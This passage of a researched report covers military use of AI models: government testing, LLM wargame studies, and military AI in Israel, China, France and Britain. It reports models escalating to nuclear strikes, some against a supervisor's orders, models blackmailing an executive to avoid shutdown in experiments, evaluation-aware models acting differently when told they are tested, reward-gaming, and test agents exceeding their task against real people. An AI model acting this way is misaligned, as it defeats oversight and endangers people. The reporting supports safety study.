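| Which models count as "covered" | The NSA's director | June 2026 order | It need not take part |
| Who gets early access | The developer, with the government | June 2026 order | Yes |
| Whether foreigners may use a model | The administration | Export controls | No, except through the courts |
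| Whether to disclose a flaw an agency found | The agencies' review board | 2017 charter | Not applicable |
| Whether to publish a flaw a company found | The company | No special authority | It decides |

The administration may be stricter in practice than these rules. VandeHei writes that it has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime, which he considers sensible. He doesn't name any of the models, and the order gives officials no power to reject one. Officials may not need that power, because a company that sells to federal agencies and has seen an export directive shut off a competitor's product has strong reasons to comply with their requests.

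Republican Senator Ted Budd discussed how to divide the work between the NSA and CAISI in his *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but also defended CAISI's work with outside researchers and companies. CAISI can explain its methods in public far more easily than an intelligence agency can, so moving the tests to the NSA adds expertise but reduces public scrutiny.

Allied governments receive the warnings, but how much else they receive isn't public. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement on AI, which the NSA carried. The agencies expected AI to transform cyber attacks within months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments,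 Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also joined the December call to replace ciphers faster.

Allies outside the testing programme have not seen the framework, and the June export directive covered all foreign nationals, which would include British and Canadian citizens. Banks and hospitals in allied countries rely on the same ciphers as American ones. An allied agency that knows only that "some" cryptography is weak can urge everyone to replace it quickly, but without more detail it can't advise a hospital on which system to replace first.

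## Simulated wars: how models behave in crises and what tests can show

The government tests described so far mostly measure whether a model can break into computers. They don't show what it would recommend if a border clash threatened to become a war. Researchers study that question with wargames, simulated conflicts in which players act as governments or commanders. Armed forces have long used them to train officers and try out plans. Since 2024 several teams have let language models play, and the models have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear war. The rules of each game strongly affect how much these results reveal about how a model would behave in a real headquarters.

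### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which one language model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose among 27 actions, from trade negotiations to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences, which all eight countries read before the next day. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations.

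The researchers gave de-escalating actions −2 points, neutral actions 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear strikes 60. Each day's score was the average of the eight countries' point totals.

Suppose that on one day five countries each take a de-escalating step, one only sends messages, one stages a show of force and one invades its neighbour. The points add up to −10 + 0 + 4 + 28 = 22, and dividing by the eight countries gives a score of 2.75. If the last country had used a nuclear weapon instead, the score would have been 6.75. It takes 14 de-escalating steps to cancel one invasion and 30 to cancel a nuclear strike. The average can mislead, because a day on which all eight countries stage a show of force scores 4, which is higher than the day with the invasion.

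Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at first, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action without warning. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training behaved worst. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models that had similar results. Some models in that study launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

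These games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models were sometimes more aggressive, but this depended on the model and its instructions. Models also behaved differently when they wrote out a discussion between team members than when they only listed the team's moves. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and changing the players' backgrounds had no realistic effect, so the models could not reproduce, for example, a cautious diplomat talking a general out of a strike.

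### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

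In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed them one to three rungs higher. The opponent would not know that the escalation was accidental.

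In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was told that defeat would destroy its government. On turn 18 it threatened to use nuclear weapons but continued only its conventional offensive. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident then turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
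| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games that reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games that reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games that reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure includes every action from the "limited nuclear use" rung upwards, but two of the higher rungs are only threats, so a few of these games may have had no nuclear explosion. The share of games with actual nuclear use is probably not much lower, because there were only three times when a player threatened the enemy's cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

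No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The deadline had the most striking effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its rivals learned to exploit it. The model reached the nuclear-use rung in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The model's win rate also rose with a deadline, from 0 of 4 to 6 of 8, but this is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time.

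It is less clear that the deadline itself caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, players read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

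The scoring also helps explain why no player gave ground. A player that pulled back while its opponent advanced would lose territory that turn, and the rules didn't reward compromises that left both sides better off. Payne's players therefore had no equivalent of the 1962 settlement that removed missiles from Cuba and Turkey, from which Kennedy and Khrushchev could both gain.

### When the rules or the wording change

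League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results when they put two nuclear-armed countries into a border crisis. Their AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players instead found ways out of the crisis, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after one country received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

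League and Dawson therefore suspect that a game's goals matter more than any warlike tendency a model picked up from Cold War texts in its training data. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its goals and its free-form moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

A much larger experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measured how often small changes to the prompt alter a model's advice. The researchers, in a joint project of CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

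In the 76 escalation scenarios, models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. They recommended a nuclear threat far more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. This rate averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, because their nuclear doctrines differ.

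The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who asked only once would not see the disagreement. Software could ask the question several times and display any differences, but consistent answers aren't necessarily safe. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

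The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike in a simulation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without any risk of retaliation. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move and left out any mention of civilians, so the high rates are not surprising. The more important result is that a seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled Claude's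 launch rate.

### From the game to a headquarters

None of these experiments can estimate how likely a model is to start a real war. The models played assigned roles, some of them written for drama. Payne described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so a model that acted recklessly in that role was partly following its instructions. Nobody would die if a player made a mistake. The menus also left out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their arms-control questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

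Human players have some of the same problems. League and Dawson point out that wargames push people towards action in a way that real crises do not. A fair comparison of people and models therefore needs both to play the same game, as they did in Lamparth and colleagues' study. Payne's study and the CSIS benchmark had no human players.

The games are still relevant to a headquarters. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but officers can still ask a model for advice, and Central Command reportedly used Claude for battle simulations during the war with Iran. Some of the features that make the games artificial are also normal in staff work. An officer might type, "We have to reopen the strait by Friday. Give me three options and recommend one." That request sets an objective and a deadline and limits the model to three options. Payne's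 results and those of League and Dawson suggest that objectives and deadlines can make a model more aggressive.

Advice can also affect a decision by leaving options out. If a model never proposes a concession, as in Payne's games, a tired commander may not notice that the option is missing. A planning staff should see forceful options, and a model that refused to list any would be useless to it. But Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

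Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that uses a language model should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that purpose. One danger is that the same model can choose a player's move and decide its outcome. If the model wrongly assumes that an enemy will retreat after a limited strike, the game will appear to confirm that the strike works. Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for failures in AI advisers. League and Dawson are more optimistic about games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. Matlin's limit is the safer rule for now because, by League and Dawson's own account, most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables.

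### When a model pursues the wrong aim

CNAS's *Off Target* focuses more on misalignment than on ordinary unreliability, such as a model giving different answers to the same question. A misaligned system consistently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

Training can reward a model for only appearing to do a task well. In one experiment, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A model that drafts intelligence assessments could similarly learn to make its work look rigorous if reviewers reward that appearance.

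A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Similarly, a supply-planning model trained on exercises in which the shortest route is always safe could learn to choose short routes rather than safe ones. Nobody would notice the error until the shortest route was dangerous, for example because an enemy had mined it.

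If a model has learned the wrong aim, making it more capable may make the problem worse. A targeting model, for example, would find the wrong targets more efficiently. War is also likely to expose hidden errors, because it produces situations that training did not cover, and the enemy tries to create more of them.

CNAS cautions that some of the most alarming behaviour, such as models blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down, came from contrived experiments, and that models in ordinary use have so far behaved less badly. But OpenAI found that GPT-5 sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations in conversations that resembled real use. Such inventions could harm an analyst even if the model was not hostile.

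In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgement is defensible for a tool that drafts travel forms, where a person can easily correct mistakes, but much harder to defend for one that helps to choose targets. Officials can't weigh the two risks well without some measure of how imperfect the alignment is.

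### Why a military model is hard to test

The simplest difficulty is that showing a low failure rate takes many tests. If a model passes a series of independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. This works only if the tests resemble real use. An enemy who discovers one kind of forged message that fools a model will send it repeatedly, and the average failure rate measured in testing will no longer be a good guide to how often the model fails.

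Realistic tests of military models need classified reports, maps and plans. Most independent researchers can't see these, so they test models on invented countries or public information. People with clearances can write better tests, but outside experts then can't correct those tests. The White House's unpublished framework has the same problem. Publishing military tests, however, would show adversaries where to look for weaknesses.

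Models also increasingly recognise tests. In some alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

More recent models change their answers when they are told they are being tested. For *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 versions of the question varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the expected military and civilian casualties. Chupilkin asked each version ten times, then repeated the experiment with one added sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

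With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. Testers who announce their purpose could therefore get a much more reassuring result than an officer would get from the same model. The experiment doesn't show how often models notice a test that nobody mentions, or that any of them meant to deceive.

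The results of even a good test go out of date when a supplier replaces the model. An informal experiment, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), illustrates this with some of the newest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 of its own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern, so a military that had tested only one of the two models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

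Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately, because its instructions, documents and tools can change how the underlying model behaves. A new version of the model, a new database or a rewritten instruction could each require another round of tests.

CNAS proposes a test that avoids some of these problems. Testers would assume that the model is working against its users, give a team of people the model's access to email or code, and see whether the safeguards catch them. The exercise doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test, and much of it remains valid when a similar model replaces the old one. CNAS also recommends buying from at least two developers, so that an independent model can check another's output.

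### What the government institutes test

Almost nothing is public about what the US and British AI testing institutes do on classified systems. In the United States, the NSA runs the classified hacking tests, and the public work of CAISI, the US institute, focuses on what a malicious user could do with a model. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CNAS wants CAISI to also study alignment, including whether models can deceive their users or communicate covertly.

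Britain's AI Security Institute also examines models before release and has found dozens of weaknesses in them. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill.

The AI Security Institute has also learned that its tests can cause harm. During a cyber exercise in summer 2026, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence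 agency GCHQ. When the institute replayed the incident, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be partly a reaction to the test.

Congress has assigned the testing of military models mainly to the agencies that use them. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models, and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified networks. These agencies have the secret data needed for realistic tests, but as customers they also want the models quickly.

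## Military use of AI models in Israel, China and Europe

In most of the cases so far, American companies own the models and the US government negotiates with them over terms. By contrast, an Israeli intelligence unit has trained its own language model, Chinese military units build on models that anyone can download, and France buys from a domestic company. Britain still relies heavily on American suppliers but is looking for alternatives.

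### Israel's targeting systems

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender to pick out people with characteristics typical of militants. These are Israel's two best-known targeting systems, and neither is a language model.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the Lavender program produced a list of tens of thousands of Palestinians and that the army bombed many of them, usually at home with their families. The army reportedly knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, a list of 30,000 names would include about 3,000 people who did not belong on it, not counting relatives killed in the same strikes. Sources told the magazine that human review was a "rubber stamp".

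In April 2024 the Israeli army denied having an AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The accusations against it come from anonymous insiders, and the army has not published figures that would help to settle the matter, such as how often analysts rejected a name. Even less is public about the accuracy of the Gospel's recommendations.

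### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wanted a language model soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access or to let it install the model on its offline network. Existing models also handled only the standard Arabic used in books and news, not the dialects spoken by the people the unit monitors.

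The unit therefore built its own language model. After October 2023 it called up reservists who worked on such models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. It trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Even calls with no intelligence value, such as a man asking a friend to meet him outside a school, were useful as training data, whether or not anyone suspected the speakers. This was because written records of spoken dialect are rare on the internet.

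There is good evidence that the model exists. Three Israeli security sources confirmed it to +972 and its partners Local Call, a Hebrew outlet, and the Guardian. The officer who led the project described it in a public lecture in 2024, and the co-founder of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on it as reservists. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has deployed it since.

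By then, smaller language models were already transcribing calls, translating them into Hebrew and flagging people whose words suggested anger or "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose people to arrest. One source said a division commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that they worried more about the number of arrests in the West Bank than about the models' accuracy. Even a perfect translation can lead to the arrest of someone who only complained about the army. Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge and on evidence they may not see, so they can't point out errors such as a misread joke.

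The case for such tools is that analysts can't listen to millions of calls, and software might find a planned attack that they would miss. The army did not answer detailed questions about the model, saying only that its use of technology goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals". Former British and American security officials thought Israel was taking greater risks with AI in intelligence analysis than their own countries were.

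Israel has not ratified Additional Protocol I, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law. The checks the army describes are internal, and it is unclear whether any court or parliamentary committee has examined how these systems work.

### How Microsoft found out, and what it cut off

After OpenAI's refusal, the Israeli army bought access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 also used Azure to store recordings of Palestinian phone calls on a huge scale. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* summarises the investigation, in which three sources from the unit said the stored calls had helped to prepare deadly airstrikes. Leaked files suggested that much of the data was in the Netherlands and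 Ireland.

Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that an outside law firm would review the allegations, and said its standard terms prohibit such use. In May, the company had reported that an earlier review found no evidence that the army had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft protects its customers' privacy. They examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

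Records like these can show that a customer stores a great deal of data and pays for AI services, but not whether the files contain phone calls or drone video. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The company had a rule against mass surveillance but could not detect violations itself, so enforcement depended on a leak.

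The practical effect was limited. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the defence ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the phone data out of Microsoft's European data centre in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's involvement.

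Even so, Microsoft could close the accounts because it ran the servers. Anthropic could not do this with Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and no outside company can do it with a model that Unit 8200 trains and runs itself.

### What Chinese tenders and military papers show

Most of the public evidence about language models in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes from its procurement notices. Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. They reported the count in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

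In its own check in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to its report in BusinessWorld. It could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders. China's defence ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to questions.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed examples. It draws on thousands of AI-related notices from three years.

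| Date of notice | What the PLA unit wanted |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek and other models and includes "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, drafting, flight path analysis and comparison of images |
| Not given | DeepSeek-based control of a group of uncrewed vehicles |
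| Not given | A DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems |

A procurement notice proves only that a unit wanted something, not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that anyone used it in the field. Even 90 notices about DeepSeek in six months would be one in 50,000, because the PLA's procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million over that period. But the PLA presumably doesn't advertise its most sensitive purchases, so actual use could be much greater than the notices suggest.

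McFaul and Bresnick say that the notices don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a larger CSET study of notices from 2023 and 2024, is explicitly about the PLA's priorities and ambitions. Nothing in the public record on China is comparable to the accounts of Maven's use in Iran.

Chinese military papers describe possible uses of AI models, and some are more promotional than careful. One claims that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Researchers at an army artillery academy disagree, and consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. They prefer the "more compact" V3, although they say it sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Their comparison is odd because the full versions of R1 and V3 have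 the same number of parameters, but they may have had smaller variants in mind.

Chinese analysts' doubts are more informative than their praise, since they had little reason to invent them. Cheung and Lau report that defence institutes found unstable response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Other Chinese analysts worry about data leaks and about losing human oversight of lethal decisions. Several journal papers recommend human control, but their recommendations do not bind commanders. The PLA answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and no independent court or free press can check how it uses AI models.

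### Why a Chinese developer has no veto

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" promotes the military use of civilian technology. It is unclear how often the state has used legal pressure on AI companies. No major Chinese developer has publicly fought the military over its terms of use the way Anthropic did in the United States. A company such as DeepSeek that objected to the use of its model in a targeting system could hardly expect a court to order the government to back down.

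The PLA may not need DeepSeek's cooperation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. A contractor can download DeepSeek's weights, install them on a closed network, retrain the model on military documents and deliver the system without DeepSeek's agreement or knowledge. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private contractor that won one of the largest PLA contracts Cheung and Lau found, builds mainly on Huawei chips.

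Private contractors of this kind are common. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found that firms reporting no state ownership won 764 AI-related contracts, the most of the three groups it compared, although state-owned companies were still the leading contractors.

| | Model on the supplier's cloud | Closed model on a military network | Open-weight model on a military network |
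| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | OpenAI's models through Azure in Israel | Claude Gov | DeepSeek in Chinese tenders |
| Can the developer or host see how staff use it? | Partly | No | No |
| Can they stop its use? | Yes, by closing the account | No, but the developer can withhold the next version | No, but the developer can stop publishing new versions |
| Who can retrain it? | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | Anyone with the skill and the computers |

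Licence terms do little to restrict copies of a model that the developer can't find. DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024, barred military use, but R1 followed a month later under a standard licence with no such limit. Meta also restricts military use of its Llama models, yet the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "very likely" adapted Meta's models, among others, for intelligence work. That judgement rests partly on patent applications and, like the tenders, gives little information about daily use.

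If armed forces use a model with open weights, an enemy can download the same model, study it and look for inputs that mislead it. Retraining may fix some of these weaknesses but not others. Publishing the weights also lets independent researchers test the original model, which they can't do with Claude Gov. However, their results may not apply to a version that a military unit has retrained in secret.

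The main control foreign governments still have is over chips. McFaul and Bresnick favour tighter limits on American chips, because Chinese companies trained many of these models on them and PLA units still ask for them. Such limits could slow development of the next model, but they would not affect the DeepSeek models that the PLA already has and can run on Huawei hardware.

### France and Mistral

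In December 2025, France's armed forces ministry awarded the French developer Mistral a three-year framework agreement. The armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission may use Mistral's models and software, according to *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026). The models run on French infrastructure, and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement.

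Public sources give more detail on who may use Mistral's models than on what the models are used for. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* suggests that army staff could use them to translate manuals, search maintenance records and draft briefings, but says it inferred these uses from Mistral's products. Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026), based on an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, gives firmer examples: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on Pendragon, a planned unit of military robots. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also lists research on robotics and embedded systems.

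In June 2026 the French armed forces ministry declared defence AI an essential security interest, which lets it use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. The minister said this could cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The statement defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so it is unclear whether an assistant that drafts contracts would qualify. Faster buying helps a ministry keep up with new models but leaves less time to test them.

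France has only partial control over its military AI. The defence ministry's classified supercomputer, Asgard, came from a partnership between the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The US government could not switch off a Mistral model on that machine, but it could restrict the supply of parts and newer chips. The ministry aims to "control the dependencies" it accepts rather than to achieve independence.

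The national approach can also make it harder to win support elsewhere in Europe. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that France failed to win EU money for Arcadia, a military command system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project seemed "too typically French". A Polish or Spanish commander might reasonably see little difference between depending on France and depending on the United States.

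It is unclear whether Mistral's contract limits what the armed forces may do with its models. The ministry did not disclose the contract's value either. French policy rejects lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control but allows partly autonomous ones. Parliament provides some public scrutiny, although public hearings can cover policy and budgets much more easily than target lists. Deputies questioned AMIAD's director in an open hearing in January 2025, and a Senate committee published a report on drones and military AI in July 2026.

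### Britain's search for a fallback

US export controls in June 2026 cut British users off from Anthropic's two most advanced models until 1 July, showing how quickly they could lose access to an American model. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by two of its academics, who think Britain has almost no chance of matching American or Chinese developers. They recommend running frontier models in Britain and negotiating guarantees of access between governments, since a commercial contract can't override an export control.

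The Ministry of Defence depends on American companies for more than AI models. It renewed its agreement with Palantir for software that supports "live operational decision making" (Ministry of Defence, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, 2026). Google won a £400 million contract for what Verdict calls a "sovereign cloud", which should give the ministry more control over its data, although an American company still supplies the technology. In June, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called reliance on a few US providers a clear vulnerability, with Palantir the most worrying example (*MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026).

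On 2 December the British government announced a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the software is meant to let the armed forces swap one supplier's model for another's without replacing the underlying systems. Another British company, Doubleword, will give the government access to open-weight models on British computers for £2 million.

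Swappable models would ease a switch like the Pentagon's move off Claude. But the contract is worth little more than 1% of the £240 million Palantir agreement, and staff would still need to test each replacement. Open-weight models are a better safeguard against a sudden cut-off, because nobody can withdraw them. But the best ones are Chinese, and the Surrey academics point out that the US government has reportedly considered restricting their use in the United States. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain's main supply of models and its fallback would both depend on American decisions.

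Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more hopeful that Britain can keep its autonomy without giving up the American alliance. That seems achievable for a model that drafts documents, since a weaker substitute would do for a few months, but it is much harder for software at the centre of a live operation.

The ministry's internal rules on dependable AI require a named senior person to answer for its responsible use. The ministry describes its new decision-support tools as human-controlled. One of them, Project Strong, would combine intelligence, propose courses of action and help to carry out cyber and information operations, according to a notice quoted in UK Defence Journal. The notice doesn't specify how much a person would have to check before approving a proposal. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign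 group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the secrecy, the weak safeguards and the reliance on contractors.

The ministry also relies on Palantir for advice on how to buy software. Palantir led a closed review of the ministry's software purchasing and recommended less paperwork and lighter scrutiny of new deals, while the ministry was awarding it the £240 million agreement without competition. *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. Officials did have a problem to solve, since earlier purchases had taken 6.5 years on average, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. But they did not disclose Palantir's role, which became public only through Freedom of Information requests.

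## Talks between states on military AI

No treaty deals specifically with the military use of AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and since 2023 they have also held summits and passed resolutions on military AI more broadly. Almost everything they have agreed to is voluntary. The United States began one of these efforts, but since 2025 it has opposed or stayed out of several others.

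### The US declaration and the summits

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states promised to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train staff to guard against automation bias, test systems for clearly defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

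The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence data, so it covers Maven. But endorsing states don't have to report to one another or admit inspectors. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of US policy, argues that the hard part is turning such principles into concrete standards for language models and agents. Two officers could both claim to have used "appropriate" judgement even if one spent five seconds on a target file and the other spent an hour.

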